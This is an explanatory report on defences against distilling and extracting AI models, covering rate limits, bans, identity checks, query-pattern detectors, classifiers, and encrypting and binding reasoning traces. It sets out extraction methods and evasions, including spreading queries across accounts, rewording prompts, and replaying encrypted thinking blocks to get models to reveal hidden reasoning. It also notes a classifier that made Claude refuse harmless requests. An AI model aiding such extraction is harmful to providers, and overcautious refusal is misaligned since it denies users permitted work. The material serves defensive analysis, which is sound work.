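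Providers have mostly introduced usage limits for reasons other than preventing distillation. Anthropic added weekly caps to its paid Claude plans in August 2025 because some subscribers were running its coding assistant around the clock and others were sharing or reselling accounts. It expected the caps to affect fewer than 5% of users, according to The Hans India's *Anthropic Sets Weekly Limits on Claude AI to Curb Misuse, Maintain Reliability*.

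Usage limits hinder extraction more when they depend on how much the provider knows about the customer. From 30 October 2026, verified subscribers to Anthropic's $200 plan no longer have a cap on each five-hour session, but they still have a weekly one. New accounts remain under a temporary limit until Anthropic has verified them, according to Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* (2026). Whatever Anthropic's commercial reasons, such a rule restricts disposable accounts most. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic also applies stricter limits to users who keep trying to extract its models' reasoning.

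### What a faster ban costs the extractor

Opening an account costs money, and the extractor recovers that cost over however many exchanges the account makes before the provider bans it. The cost of the account per exchange is

c / (r × t)

where c is the price of opening an account, r the number of exchanges it makes per day and t its lifetime in days. Assume that an account costs $5 and makes 860 exchanges a day. If it lives for ten days, it makes 8,600 exchanges, and the account adds about $0.0006 to the cost of each. If it lives for two hours, it makes about 72, and the account adds about $0.07 to each. For the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, the total cost of accounts would rise from about $88,000 to $10.5 million. The extractor pays for the use of the model on top of this, unless it has stolen the card or key.

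An extractor could run out of accounts before it runs out of money. To sustain 3 million exchanges a day at the same rate per account, it would need about 350 new accounts a day if each lasted ten days, and about 42,000 if each lasted two hours. Anthropic believes that proxy networks control hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. At 42,000 a day, a stock of 300,000 would last about a week.

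Extractors can respond by using each account faster. If an account makes its 860 exchanges within two hours, about seven a minute, the cost falls to $0.006 per exchange. An hourly request limit prevents this but has little effect on long-lived accounts, so fast bans and rate limits work much better together than either does alone.

Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some in less than two hours. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* counts the two hours from the start of a campaign. Neither source gives a typical account lifetime, which matters more than the speed of the fastest bans. If 90% of accounts last two hours and 10% last ten days, the few long-lived accounts carry most of the traffic. The average account then makes about 925 exchanges and costs the extractor half a cent per exchange, a thirteenth of what it would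 cost if every ban took two hours.

Fast bans are also a poor defence against small-scale data collection. Even at $0.07 per exchange, the accounts needed to collect 52,000 examples, the size of the Alpaca dataset, would cost only about $3,600.

OpenAI reports how many accounts it acts against each week, but not how quickly it acts. The weekly number has ranged from thousands to tens of thousands, according to the Spanish outlet OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), and the company acts against a whole network once it has confirmed a violation. The pace rose significantly over the summer, which could mean that OpenAI got better at finding extractors, that there were more of them, or that the same operators were opening new accounts each week. The July campaign began at a low volume on the 1st, requests surged on the 24th and 25th, and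 OpenAI had fully disrupted it by the 28th, so some accounts may have survived for weeks before the surge.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims a 90% to 99% reduction in harvested data, but it is also hard to tell how much bans contributed. According to CNN Chile, reasoning extraction fell after Anthropic introduced a classifier that examines requests, and the company was making other changes in the same period.

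### Identity checks and the burden on honest customers

Identity checks raise c, the price of opening an account. If passing one costs an extractor $50 instead of $5, each exchange from a two-hour account costs $0.70. Anthropic can require verification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. In February it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. The stricter checks are likely to be hardest on students and new companies, because they often have the least paperwork to show.

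An identity check confirms only that an identity looks valid. Extractors already use false identities and could pay real people to open accounts. Someone using a stolen API key avoids the check because the key's owner has already passed it.

Selective checks spare most customers, but they affect people whose connections resemble an extractor's, including travellers and anyone who uses a VPN, a service that hides a user's IP address. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, and Clubic points out that legitimate users blocked by mistake may have to pay.

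The companies' figures do not include a false positive rate for bans. Anthropic's rate of less than 0.1% applies to blocked requests, and even a rate that low could cause many wrongful bans if it applied to accounts. If a provider had 10 million accounts, 20,000 of which belonged to extractors, a system that caught all 20,000 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would ban nearly 10,000 innocent customers, about a third of everyone it banned. Linking accounts also concentrates the errors, because one wrong link can shut out a whole class or office on the same day.

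Privacy has received little attention in coverage of these defences. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* relayed one reader's remark that Anthropic seemed to be announcing how easily it could identify its users, but didn't discuss the subject further. The remark has some force because, although most online services keep addresses and payment details, Anthropic combined such records with public profiles to identify individual researchers. A provider can't know in advance which customers will belong to a cluster, so it has to keep linkable records on all of them.

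Both companies also share indicators of extraction with other AI providers. OpenAI does so to help them find the same activity on their own platforms, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. If those indicators include the IP address or payment card of someone a company has wrongly linked to extraction, its competitors could repeat the mistake.

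Some business customers avoid part of this record-keeping through zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store their exchanges. In its review of biological research, Anthropic listed abuse of these arrangements as one way state-linked users had evaded its controls, and concluded that identifying misuse requires keeping some data. But a hospital or law firm may be able to use the model only if the provider promises to keep nothing.

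## Detecting extraction from the pattern of queries

A provider cannot link an account to others if it has its own payment card and address and a plausible history. The account's queries may still reveal extraction, because an extractor chooses questions whose answers will help train a student model, whereas an ordinary customer wants the answers themselves. Researchers first used this difference to protect small image classifiers, years before companies reported large-scale extraction from chatbots. Their detectors were simple, but they relied on properties of image queries that requests to a language model mostly lack.

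### PRADA's test of distances

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed one of the first such detectors. Extractors at that time typically had too few real images, so they generated many artificial variations of the ones they had. These variations are unusually close to the originals, and PRADA looks for this closeness.

PRADA treats an image as a long list of pixel values. When an account sends a new image x, the program notes which class the model assigned to it and compares it with earlier images from the same account in the same class. It records the distance to the nearest one:

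d(x) = min over y of √( Σⱼ (xⱼ − yⱼ)² )

where y runs over the earlier images and j over the pixels.

Honest users don't usually make new images by altering earlier ones, and the distances between their images tend to form a bell curve, or normal distribution, with most values near the average. If an extractor sends variations of its own images, the distances can form two peaks instead. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. If the extractor makes a variation by changing every pixel by 0.1, the variation always lies 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its original. Two 7s that different people wrote might be 8 apart. An account that sends 100 real images and then one variation of each therefore has about half its distances near 8 and half at 2.8.

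PRADA measures the departure from a bell curve with the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard statistical test of normality. It sorts the n recorded distances from smallest to largest and computes

W = ( Σᵢ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎ )² / Σᵢ ( dᵢ − d̄ )²

where d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance and d̄ the average. The constants aᵢ come from the values one would expect in a sorted sample of n numbers from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 if the distances follow a bell curve and falls as they depart from it. For the account with two peaks, W is about 0.64 if all the larger distances are exactly 8.

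Once it has more than 100 distances, the program discards extreme values and calculates W, repeating the calculation as new queries arrive. It raises an alarm when W drops below a threshold. The provider sets the threshold based on ordinary traffic, since a higher one catches extractors sooner but also flags more honest users. A threshold of 0.9 would catch the account in the example easily. Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA could detect all earlier extraction attacks with no false positives.

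This result depended on how the earlier attacks worked. W reflects only the shape of the distribution, not what the images show, so an extractor who sends real but irrelevant pictures may pass the test. *D-ADD* (2025), which presents a later defence, demonstrates this with an attack called Knockoff Nets. In one test, the attack sent pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits. PRADA was insensitive to this kind of copying, presumably because the clothing pictures, like honest users' digits, weren't variations of one another. An extractor who prefers artificial images can add filler queries to make the distances look normal again, but has to pay for the extra queries.

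### Examining the content, and charging in computation

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduced VarDetect, a monitor that examines the content of queries. It uses a modified variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the original. Similar inputs get similar lists, so an extractor's inputs tend to get different lists from those of ordinary users. VarDetect tracks the lists for each user's queries and raises an alarm when their distribution no longer resembles normal use. Pictures of shoes sent to a digit classifier should stand out even if the distances between them form a perfect bell curve.

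In Pal and colleagues' tests, VarDetect separated three types of attacker queries from ordinary ones and raised an alarm for each type. When they used it as an automatic defence, the copied models performed poorly. VarDetect also detected adaptive extractors who knew it was in use. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) notes that a monitor that takes earlier queries into account can detect gradual changes in behaviour that checking each query separately might miss.

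An alarm from a statistical test is weak grounds for banning a customer. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes a milder response, in which users must solve a computational puzzle before they can read the model's answer. In a typical puzzle, the user's computer combines a text from the provider with one number after another and passes each combination through a scrambling function until a result starts with k binary zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, but the provider can check the solution in one. Each additional zero doubles the work, so seven more multiply it by 128.

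The difficulty of the puzzle depends on how much information the account's queries have drawn from the model so far. To estimate this with PATE, a technique from privacy research, the provider divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has these models vote on every query. If 95 out of 100 agree, removing any one part of the data would hardly affect the outcome, so the answer reveals little about the data. The answer reveals more when the vote is split, as it tends to be for an extractor's unusual queries. The provider adds up these estimates over the account's whole history.

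According to the paper, this raises the computing effort for an extractor by up to 100 times, while ordinary users need at most about twice as much. If the model normally takes one second per answer, 10,000 queries could take more than eleven days instead of less than three hours. An ordinary user with 20 queries would wait up to 40 seconds instead of 20. The model's answers stay the same, so an honest user whom the system wrongly suspects loses only time.

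### Why language models are harder to protect this way

A picture of a shoe is a suspicious query to a digit classifier, because the classifier has only one purpose. People use language models to write wedding speeches, translate contracts and repair software, sometimes in the same afternoon, so hardly any topic is suspicious. Extractors can also take prompts written by real people from exam papers or programming forums. When Moonshot relayed its own customers' requests to Claude, the requests came from honest users of another product, so a detector that compared their wording with that of other honest users would find no difference.

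Distances between queries are not much more useful. A provider can measure them by converting text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together. But these distances don't form a bell curve for honest users. A coding agent usually sends the whole conversation so far with each call, so successive queries are almost identical until the programmer starts a new task and the distance jumps. PRADA would find two peaks, as it does for an extractor with artificial images, and flag the programmer.

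Software tests are especially hard to tell from data collection. Suppose a company has built a customer-service assistant on Claude and keeps 2,000 questions for testing it. Whenever the company changes the assistant's long instruction, a program sends all 2,000 questions within minutes, each wrapped in that instruction, and has the model grade the answers. Anthropic described the hallmarks of distillation as a massive volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive structures, and content that is valuable for training. The company's test is large, narrow and repetitive, and if the product were a coding assistant, the content would also be valuable for training.

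Counting distinct questions helps the provider somewhat. Fifty runs of the test produce 100,000 requests but only 2,000 distinct questions, while an extractor generally wants more variety. But the count doesn't rule out every honest customer, because a retailer that uses the model to sort 100,000 product reviews also sends one template filled with 100,000 different texts. The retailer differs from an extractor most clearly in the answers it receives, since a student model learns little from the words "positive" and "negative". An honest company that has the model write detailed explanations of 100,000 legal clauses would look much more like an extractor.

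Even a perfect detector needs enough queries from an account to test. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that extractors can bypass PRADA and its successors by distributing queries over many accounts, each of which behaves like an ordinary user. Their criticism covers both the detector in *D-ADD*, which examines the distribution of each account's queries, and QUEEN, which estimates how sensitive an account's queries are and alters the output probabilities once that estimate passes a threshold. PRADA would not have started its test on the users in OpenAI's July case, who averaged about four suspicious requests each.

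The provider can instead pool the queries of all accounts it has linked to one operator. This helps when the operator works for only one laboratory. But Anthropic found a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so its pooled queries would look close to ordinary traffic. Diao and colleagues therefore propose changing how the model draws its answers, a defence that doesn't require identifying the extractor.

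Proof of work would also be poorly suited to frontier models. To estimate leakage with PATE, a provider would have to train dozens of language models on separate parts of its data, which would be prohibitively expensive at that scale. The running total of estimated leakage also resets with each new account. And the puzzles run on ordinary processors, which an AI laboratory can obtain easily, so solving them would take up little of its scarce AI chip capacity.

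### What providers look for now

Providers now rely heavily on classifiers trained on examples of extraction and ordinary use. A classifier scores how likely a request is to be an extraction attempt, and the provider blocks or investigates requests that score above a threshold. Anthropic announced in February that it had built several classifiers, along with systems that recognise patterns of behaviour in API traffic. These are designed to detect, among other things, attempts to elicit reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which produces reasoning traces to train on.

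Few customers need a full record of the model's reasoning, so a request for it is stronger evidence of extraction than an ordinary programming question. The classifier can act on the first such request, without waiting for an account history. It still has to deal with honest requests that look similar, such as a mathematics teacher's request for the steps to a given solution.

OpenAI uses both input and output classifiers, according to Asianet Newsable. An input classifier examines the request before the model answers, and an output classifier examines the text the model produces. The output classifier has an advantage when an extractor invents a new way of asking, because the leaked reasoning may look much the same. It has to work quickly, however, since chatbots and APIs often stream an answer while the model is still writing it. After the July campaign, OpenAI added checks that hold back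 streamed text if it might expose reasoning, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also lists training the model itself as a measure. Such training would let the model refuse some attempts that a classifier misses.

Classifiers of this kind don't detect someone who collects ordinary answers. To detect that, providers have to look for similarities between requests from different accounts. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Each request might be harmless, but hundreds of unrelated people are unlikely to write the same unusual instruction.

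The providers haven't published their matching methods. A common technique from plagiarism detection breaks each text into overlapping sequences of three words and calculates

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of sequences in the two texts. If two requests share a 60-word instruction followed by different questions of 20 words, they have 58 sequences in common and 20 more each, assuming no sequence repeats. J is then 58/98, or about 0.59, while two unrelated requests typically score close to zero.

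A program that rewords the instruction for each account can lower this score without changing the meaning. Comparing embeddings is harder to defeat by rewording, but it also matches more requests from honest users. Searching for an exact pattern may miss many extractors. In OpenAI's July case, a wider search for similar prompts found more than three times as many users as the exact pattern did, although some of them may not have been extractors.

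Identical instructions can have an innocent explanation. For example, a popular writing app may add the same hidden instruction to every customer's request, making thousands of accounts appear to use one script. Before treating a shared template as suspicious, a provider has to rule out known apps and look for other signs of coordination. *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek, reports that Anthropic combines similar wording with signals such as payment methods and the timing of requests.

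### Two stages of classification

Checking every request carefully would take a lot of computation, since the classifier may itself be a large language model. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier against distillation. News coverage doesn't explain what each stage does, but Anthropic's earlier *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage design for stopping users from tricking Claude into giving dangerous help. In that design, the first stage is a probe, a small program that reads the numbers Claude computes internally while processing an exchange. The probe adds very little computation because Claude has to compute those numbers anyway. It screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic says the whole system adds about 1% to the computation required.

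Suppose that a distillation classifier works the same way, and that the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as answering the request while the second classifier uses 20%. If the probe sends 4% of traffic to the second classifier, the average overhead is 0.1% + 0.04 × 20%, or 0.9%. False positives also fall. If the second classifier wrongly flags 2.5% of the honest requests it receives, the system blocks only 0.04 × 0.025 = 0.1% of all honest requests. However, an extraction attempt escapes if either stage misses it. If the first stage detects 98% of attempts and the second detects 97% of those it receives, the system catches 95%.

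Anthropic runs its distillation classifier on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic plans to add the classifier to any future model powerful enough to attract distillers. Internal and external teams tried to get past the filters, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found.

### The result Anthropic reported in October

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced a 90% to 99% reduction in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, citing "early evidence". The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that the number was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". At a 90% reduction, distillers still obtain ten times as many tokens as at 99%.

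Anthropic counted these tokens on its own platform, and extraction it failed to recognise could change the result considerably. Suppose extractors used to obtain 100 million reasoning tokens a day by methods Anthropic knew. If they now obtain 2 million by those methods and 8 million by a method Anthropic hasn't noticed, Anthropic would measure a fall of 98% when the real fall was 90%. No outside check of the result is known. KultureGeek also notes that extractors may have moved to other providers, so a fall on Anthropic's platform doesn't show that they have given up.

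The figure covers several defences at once, so it doesn't measure what the classifier achieves by itself. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three: controls on how stored reasoning can move between accounts, the two-stage classifier, and restrictions on persistent offenders.

The figure also does not measure distillation as a whole. An extractor could collect as many of Claude's final answers, tool calls or grades of other models' work as before without obtaining any hidden reasoning tokens, and Anthropic's number would not change. The reduction still matters, because most of the campaigns in Anthropic's September report sought reasoning traces. But extractors who lose access to reasoning may put more effort into collecting ordinary answers, which are harder to recognise as extraction.

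Anthropic described the new system as "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons". The same robustness gives more protection against distillation. Someone seeking help with a weapon may need only one useful answer, so a filter that lets through one attempt in twenty could fail completely. If a distiller wanted a hundred thousand reasoning traces, the same filter would block 95% of them and leave many failed attempts for the provider to investigate. However, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences, according to KultureGeek. The first weeks of data may therefore show only how the system performs against methods designed for the old one.

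The company also reported a false positive rate below 0.1%. Since 24 September, it has charged for some of the requests it blocks before Claude answers, but only when the filter responsible has an error rate below that level. Like proof of work, the charge is meant to make suspicious use harder to sustain without changing what other customers receive, and to discourage extractors from trying one wording after another until something works.

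The charge is probably too small to stop a well-funded laboratory. At five cents each, the 12,000 test requests that one laboratory used to find working techniques would have cost $600. If the filter wrongly flags the full 0.1% of requests, an honest developer who sends 50,000 a month might lose $2.50, and would probably be bothered more by the 50 failed requests than by the charge.

### How many alarms are right

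A false positive rate of 0.1% does not mean that 99.9% of alarms are correct. Their accuracy also depends on how common extraction is. If p is the share of requests that are extraction, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false positive rate, then the share of flagged requests that really are extraction is

p·s / ( p·s + (1 − p)·f )

The Straits Times and KultureGeek report no detection rate for Anthropic's classifier. With an assumed 95% and a false positive rate of exactly 0.1%, a million requests would produce these results:

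| Share of requests that are extraction | Extraction attempts | Caught | Honest requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. When extraction is rare, even a tiny error rate on the many honest requests produces more false alarms than there are extraction attempts.

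The row that applies to Claude is uncertain. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day would be 1% of traffic if Claude handled 300 million requests a day and 0.1% if it handled 3 billion, and only some of Alibaba's exchanges were requests for reasoning. The alarms also become less reliable when the defence succeeds. If it drives away 99% of extractors, the share of extraction could fall from 1% to about 0.01%, and nine out of ten flags would then fall on honest users. A provider might mistake the growing proportion of false alarms for a sign that the classifier has got worse.

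A provider could reduce the harm from false alarms by looking at several requests before it punishes anyone. If errors occur independently at a rate of 0.1%, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, but only about a one in nine million chance of triggering ten or more. An account that makes 1,000 extraction attempts would trigger about 950 alarms. A rule that blocks individual flagged requests but bans only accounts with many flags would therefore protect most honest customers from losing their accounts.

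This calculation is too favourable because errors aren't independent. A mathematics teacher who triggers the classifier once is likely to trigger it again the next day with a similar question. False alarms concentrate on people whose work resembles extraction, such as those who test AI models or study how they reason. The average rate over all traffic can be very low even if these users are blocked repeatedly, so a useful audit would report false alarms separately for different kinds of customer.

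The harm from a mistake also depends on what happens to a flagged request. According to the forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, when a request to Claude Fable is flagged for distillation, Anthropic passes it to the less capable Opus model and tells the user. An honest user then gets a weaker answer instead of none, and knows why. The post argues that Anthropic's earlier classifiers often flagged harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier version of its classifiers against dangerous requests made Claude refuse more harmless ones, and said the newer version has a much lower refusal rate.

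### How extractors respond

An extractor who knows about a classifier can vary the wording of its requests, use more accounts, or hide extraction attempts among ordinary requests. Hiding them brings the number of alarms from an account close to what an honest user might cause. If three of an account's 1,000 requests are extraction attempts, those will trigger about three alarms, and the rest perhaps one by mistake. About 8% of honest accounts with 1,000 requests would have at least three alarms by chance, so the provider couldn't ban every account with that many. But the extractor then has to pay for more than 300 requests per attempt, unless other people send the ordinary ones. A proxy network already has customers who send and pay for such requests.

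Providers can retrain a classifier on the attempts it missed, and the extractor can then search for new wording. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has already blocked several indirect ways of asking for reasoning. Keeping the details secret helps the provider, although extractors can still learn from which requests it blocks. Providers can slow this learning by charging for blocked requests and banning accounts quickly.

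Extractors can also avoid the classifier by using models or platforms that don't run it. Anthropic's less advanced models don't necessarily have it, though they also offer less to copy. Cloud platforms and resellers pose a greater problem because they may give access to the same strong models with less monitoring. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI still had to ensure that partner-hosted versions of its models had the same protection as its own products.

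## Hiding, summarising and encrypting a model's reasoning

A provider must decide what text to keep secret before classifiers can try to stop people from extracting it. Before models wrote out long reasoning, the most valuable thing to withhold was usually the model's output probabilities.

### Withholding probabilities

Suppose a bank offers a model that approves or refuses loans based on two numbers, an applicant's income x₁ and debts x₂, each on a suitable scale. The model calculates the probability p of approval from

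ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and an extractor wants to find w₁, w₂ and b. If the API returns p, three queries are enough. An applicant with no income and no debts gets a probability of 0.27, which makes the left side −1, so b = −1. An income of 1 without debts gets 0.73, or +1 on the left side, so w₁ = 2. Debts of 1 without income get 0.047, or −3, so w₂ = −2. The extractor now has the whole model.

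If the API returns only a label, the same three queries yield "refuse", "approve" and "refuse". The extractor then has to search for the points where the decision changes. For an applicant without debts, the decision changes at an income of 0.5, and halving the interval between 0 and 1 ten times locates this point to within a thousandth. A similar search at a different income gives a second point, and the two points determine the line between approval and refusal. The two searches take about twenty queries instead of three.

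The extractor still can't tell whether the parameters are 2, −2 and −1 or 4, −4 and −2, because both sets produce the same decisions. But someone who only wants a model that makes the same decisions doesn't need to know which set is correct, so withholding probabilities protects better against an exact copy than against a useful one.

Returning only the label also makes a model less useful to honest customers. A lender may want to approve an applicant with a probability of 0.99 automatically and have an employee review one with 0.51, but both would receive the label "approve". Providers can compromise by rounding the probabilities or returning only the highest few, but this may still reveal enough for an attack. Carlini's team needed only the top few because customers could also adjust the scores of chosen tokens.

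One fix the team proposed was to stop customers from using both features in the same request. OpenAI and Google each added restrictions that made the attack harder. Removing the probabilities raises the attacker's costs, but the attack is still possible while customers can adjust scores. An attacker can raise a token's score until the model picks it, and the smallest increase that works shows how far the token was behind the model's top choice. The attacker finds that increase by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, as in the loan example.

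These restrictions matter less for distillation, because an extractor can repeat its queries or train on the text. That text became much more valuable when reasoning models arrived.

### Why extractors want the reasoning

A student model that has to multiply 37 by 48 without showing any working might give the right answer, 1,776, a probability of 0.02. Training on the answer alone raises that probability, but the student may only memorise the answer. Suppose the teacher's trace is "37 × 50 = 1,850; 37 × 2 = 74; 1,850 − 74 = 1,776". The student might already give each of these results a probability of 0.9, given the steps before it. It then has little to learn at any single step, and the method it does learn, rounding up and subtracting the excess, also works for 62 × 98.

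On longer tasks, the trace includes failed attempts. For example, the correction to a program may be a single changed line, while the trace contains three wrong guesses about the cause and the test that ruled out each one. Training a student only on corrections gives it no examples of how to recover from a wrong guess. OpenAI similarly values its models' traces because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. The student's mathematics score fell sharply when Jiang removed all reasoning from the training answers, which fits this explanation.

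However, providers rarely withhold everything. They usually show customers a summary of the reasoning, and customers also see the tool calls when a task involves other programs. How much hiding the trace helps depends on how much the trace would add to what an extractor can already see.

### OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries

In an internal study it described in November 2026, OpenAI tested whether a student model could acquire skills useful for cyberattacks by training on a teacher model's harmless work. The teacher had worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to OKdiario.

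OpenAI began every training run with the same pretrained student model. It trained one version on the teacher's exact reasoning traces and the other on what a customer would normally see, which is the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and interactions with tools. Since both versions started with the same abilities, a later difference between them is reasonable evidence of what the exact traces added.

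OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning to train the students to reproduce the teacher's material token by token. After this stage, the student trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning removed much of the advantage. OKdiario reports that the student with exact traces stayed ahead only at the highest level of inference compute tested (the computation a model uses to work out its answer). At lower levels, the student trained on summaries did better. Asianet Newsable says that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets" but omits this reversal.

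One possible explanation is that full traces are long. A student that imitates them may learn to explore many ideas before settling on one, which helps only if it can generate enough tokens to finish. A student trained on summaries may learn to reason briefly and then discover some of the missing steps during reinforcement learning. The reported results don't test this explanation.

The result after reinforcement learning is probably closer to what a serious extractor would achieve. OpenAI told Congress in February that Chinese developers were combining distilled data with reinforcement learning. Hiding traces appears to hinder such developers less than the fine-tuning result suggests, though it hinders developers who can only fine-tune more.

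The remaining advantage could still matter a great deal for security. The exact traces continued to help when a model worked for hours, and someone looking for a serious flaw in widely used software might pay for that much work. OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. The evidence supports this cautious wording, but OKdiario and Asianet Newsable give only the direction of the differences, not their size.

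The study also gives little evidence of what a provider would gain by withholding more. Both students learned from the teacher's answers and tool calls. If most of the skill transfers through those, a provider could hide every reasoning trace and still lose most of what it wanted to protect.

### How reasoning travels through an API

Hiding the reasoning from a customer is easy in a single exchange, because the provider can just leave it out. It becomes harder when the conversation continues. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to repair a program. The exchange could run as follows:

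1. The customer's software, the client, sends the request, the system prompt (the developer's general instructions) and a list of tools the model may use.
2. The model reasons about the likely cause and decides to run a test.
3. The API returns the request to run the test, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning. A separate model may write the summary.
4. The client runs the test and sends the result back, together with the whole conversation so far.
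5. The model continues from its earlier reasoning.

The last step requires the original reasoning. Without it, the model's context would show that it had requested a test, but not which explanation the test was meant to check. A summary might keep the main idea but omit a detail that the next step depends on.

The provider can store the reasoning on its own servers and give the client a short code that identifies it. The client returns the code with its next request, and the server looks up the reasoning. This keeps the text inside the company, but the provider has to store reasoning for every unfinished conversation, including those of customers who have asked it to store nothing.

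Alternatively, the provider can encrypt the reasoning and give the client the encrypted block. Tom's Hardware explains that the client can't read the block but sends it back with each request, so the provider doesn't have to store it. The server decrypts the block and adds the reasoning to the model's context, the text the model uses to generate its response. Anthropic calls its encrypted records "thinking blocks".

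Encryption protects the reasoning only while the block is outside the provider's system. Once the server decrypts the block, the model can read the reasoning and repeat it to the customer. Keeping it secret then depends on the model's refusal to repeat it and on any filters that check its output. The client can also keep copies of the encrypted block without having the key.

In 2026, extractors and security researchers got models to reveal the text in such blocks by reusing them outside their original conversations. According to the Tribune, OpenAI said that nobody had broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations. The method worked because the API accepted genuine blocks where they didn't belong.

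### Binding the reasoning to its origin

Providers responded by limiting where a block works. A common cryptographic technique for this is a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the secret key can calculate. The server could compute

tag = MAC(key; block, H(context), account, model)

where H(context) is a hash, a short fingerprint of the system prompt, tools and messages that came before the reasoning. Changing even one character of the context produces a different hash. When the block comes back, the server recalculates the tag from the conversation, account and model in the new request. If the result differs from the original tag, the server doesn't let the model read the block. Anthropic and OpenAI may use different methods, but they have introduced checks of this sort.

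Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check of the same name, in which the API verifies that each thinking block returns with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the API returns an error. Developers can instead choose to have the API remove the affected blocks and list what it removed, in which case the model answers without its earlier reasoning. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released in November, if someone rewrites an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

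Both companies also restrict which models can read the reasoning. An older model may be easier to prompt into repeating its context, which would expose any stronger model's reasoning that it can read. Older OpenAI models can no longer read reasoning from GPT-6.2, and Anthropic prevents its older models from reading traces from recent ones, according to KultureGeek.

A provider can also check that each encrypted block is used only by the account that created it. Suppose an extractor has saved 50,000 conversations with their encrypted blocks when the provider bans its account. Without this check, it could open a new account and keep trying to recover the reasoning. The check makes the saved blocks useless after the ban, unless the new account is linked to the old one. Anthropic gives this as one reason for the check. Another is privacy, since a thinking block may contain personal information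 that someone sharing a transcript can't see and doesn't know is there.

Anthropic introduced these restrictions in stages:

| Claude models | Conversation check for API accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Conversation check for older API accounts | Account check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

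The company started with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. This spared established customers an abrupt change, but it also made older accounts more valuable to extractors, who can replace a banned new account for a few dollars but cannot create one dated before 31 August. The extension to all accounts closes this gap for the 5.2 models.

The conversation check covers accounts on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry as well as Anthropic's own platform. Outside Anthropic's platform, the cloud company may be the only one that sees the queries. The check works even where the model's developer can't monitor conversations, because a server can verify a tag without anyone examining what the customer wrote.

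But binding cannot stop a customer from asking the model, in the original conversation, to include its reasoning in the visible answer, because the account, model and context are all correct. To stop this, providers have to train the model to refuse, and use classifiers to check requests and outputs. OKdiario reports that OpenAI trains its models to recognise extraction attempts while still giving the explanations that customers legitimately ask for. OpenAI's output checks also cover the data a model sends to tools, since a search query or file could otherwise reveal a reasoning trace that never appears in the answer.

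### OpenAI's extraction tests

OpenAI measured the combined effect of these defences using attacks designed to recover reasoning from an earlier request and attacks designed to obtain the reasoning for the request in progress.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | Success against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
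| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI ran the tests internally with six attacker models, which adapted their attempts to the target's responses, and combined the models' results. The tests were "black-box", which normally means that the attacker can send requests and see the answers but can't inspect the system. An adaptive test is much more demanding than replaying a fixed list of old attacks, which a provider could block one by one.

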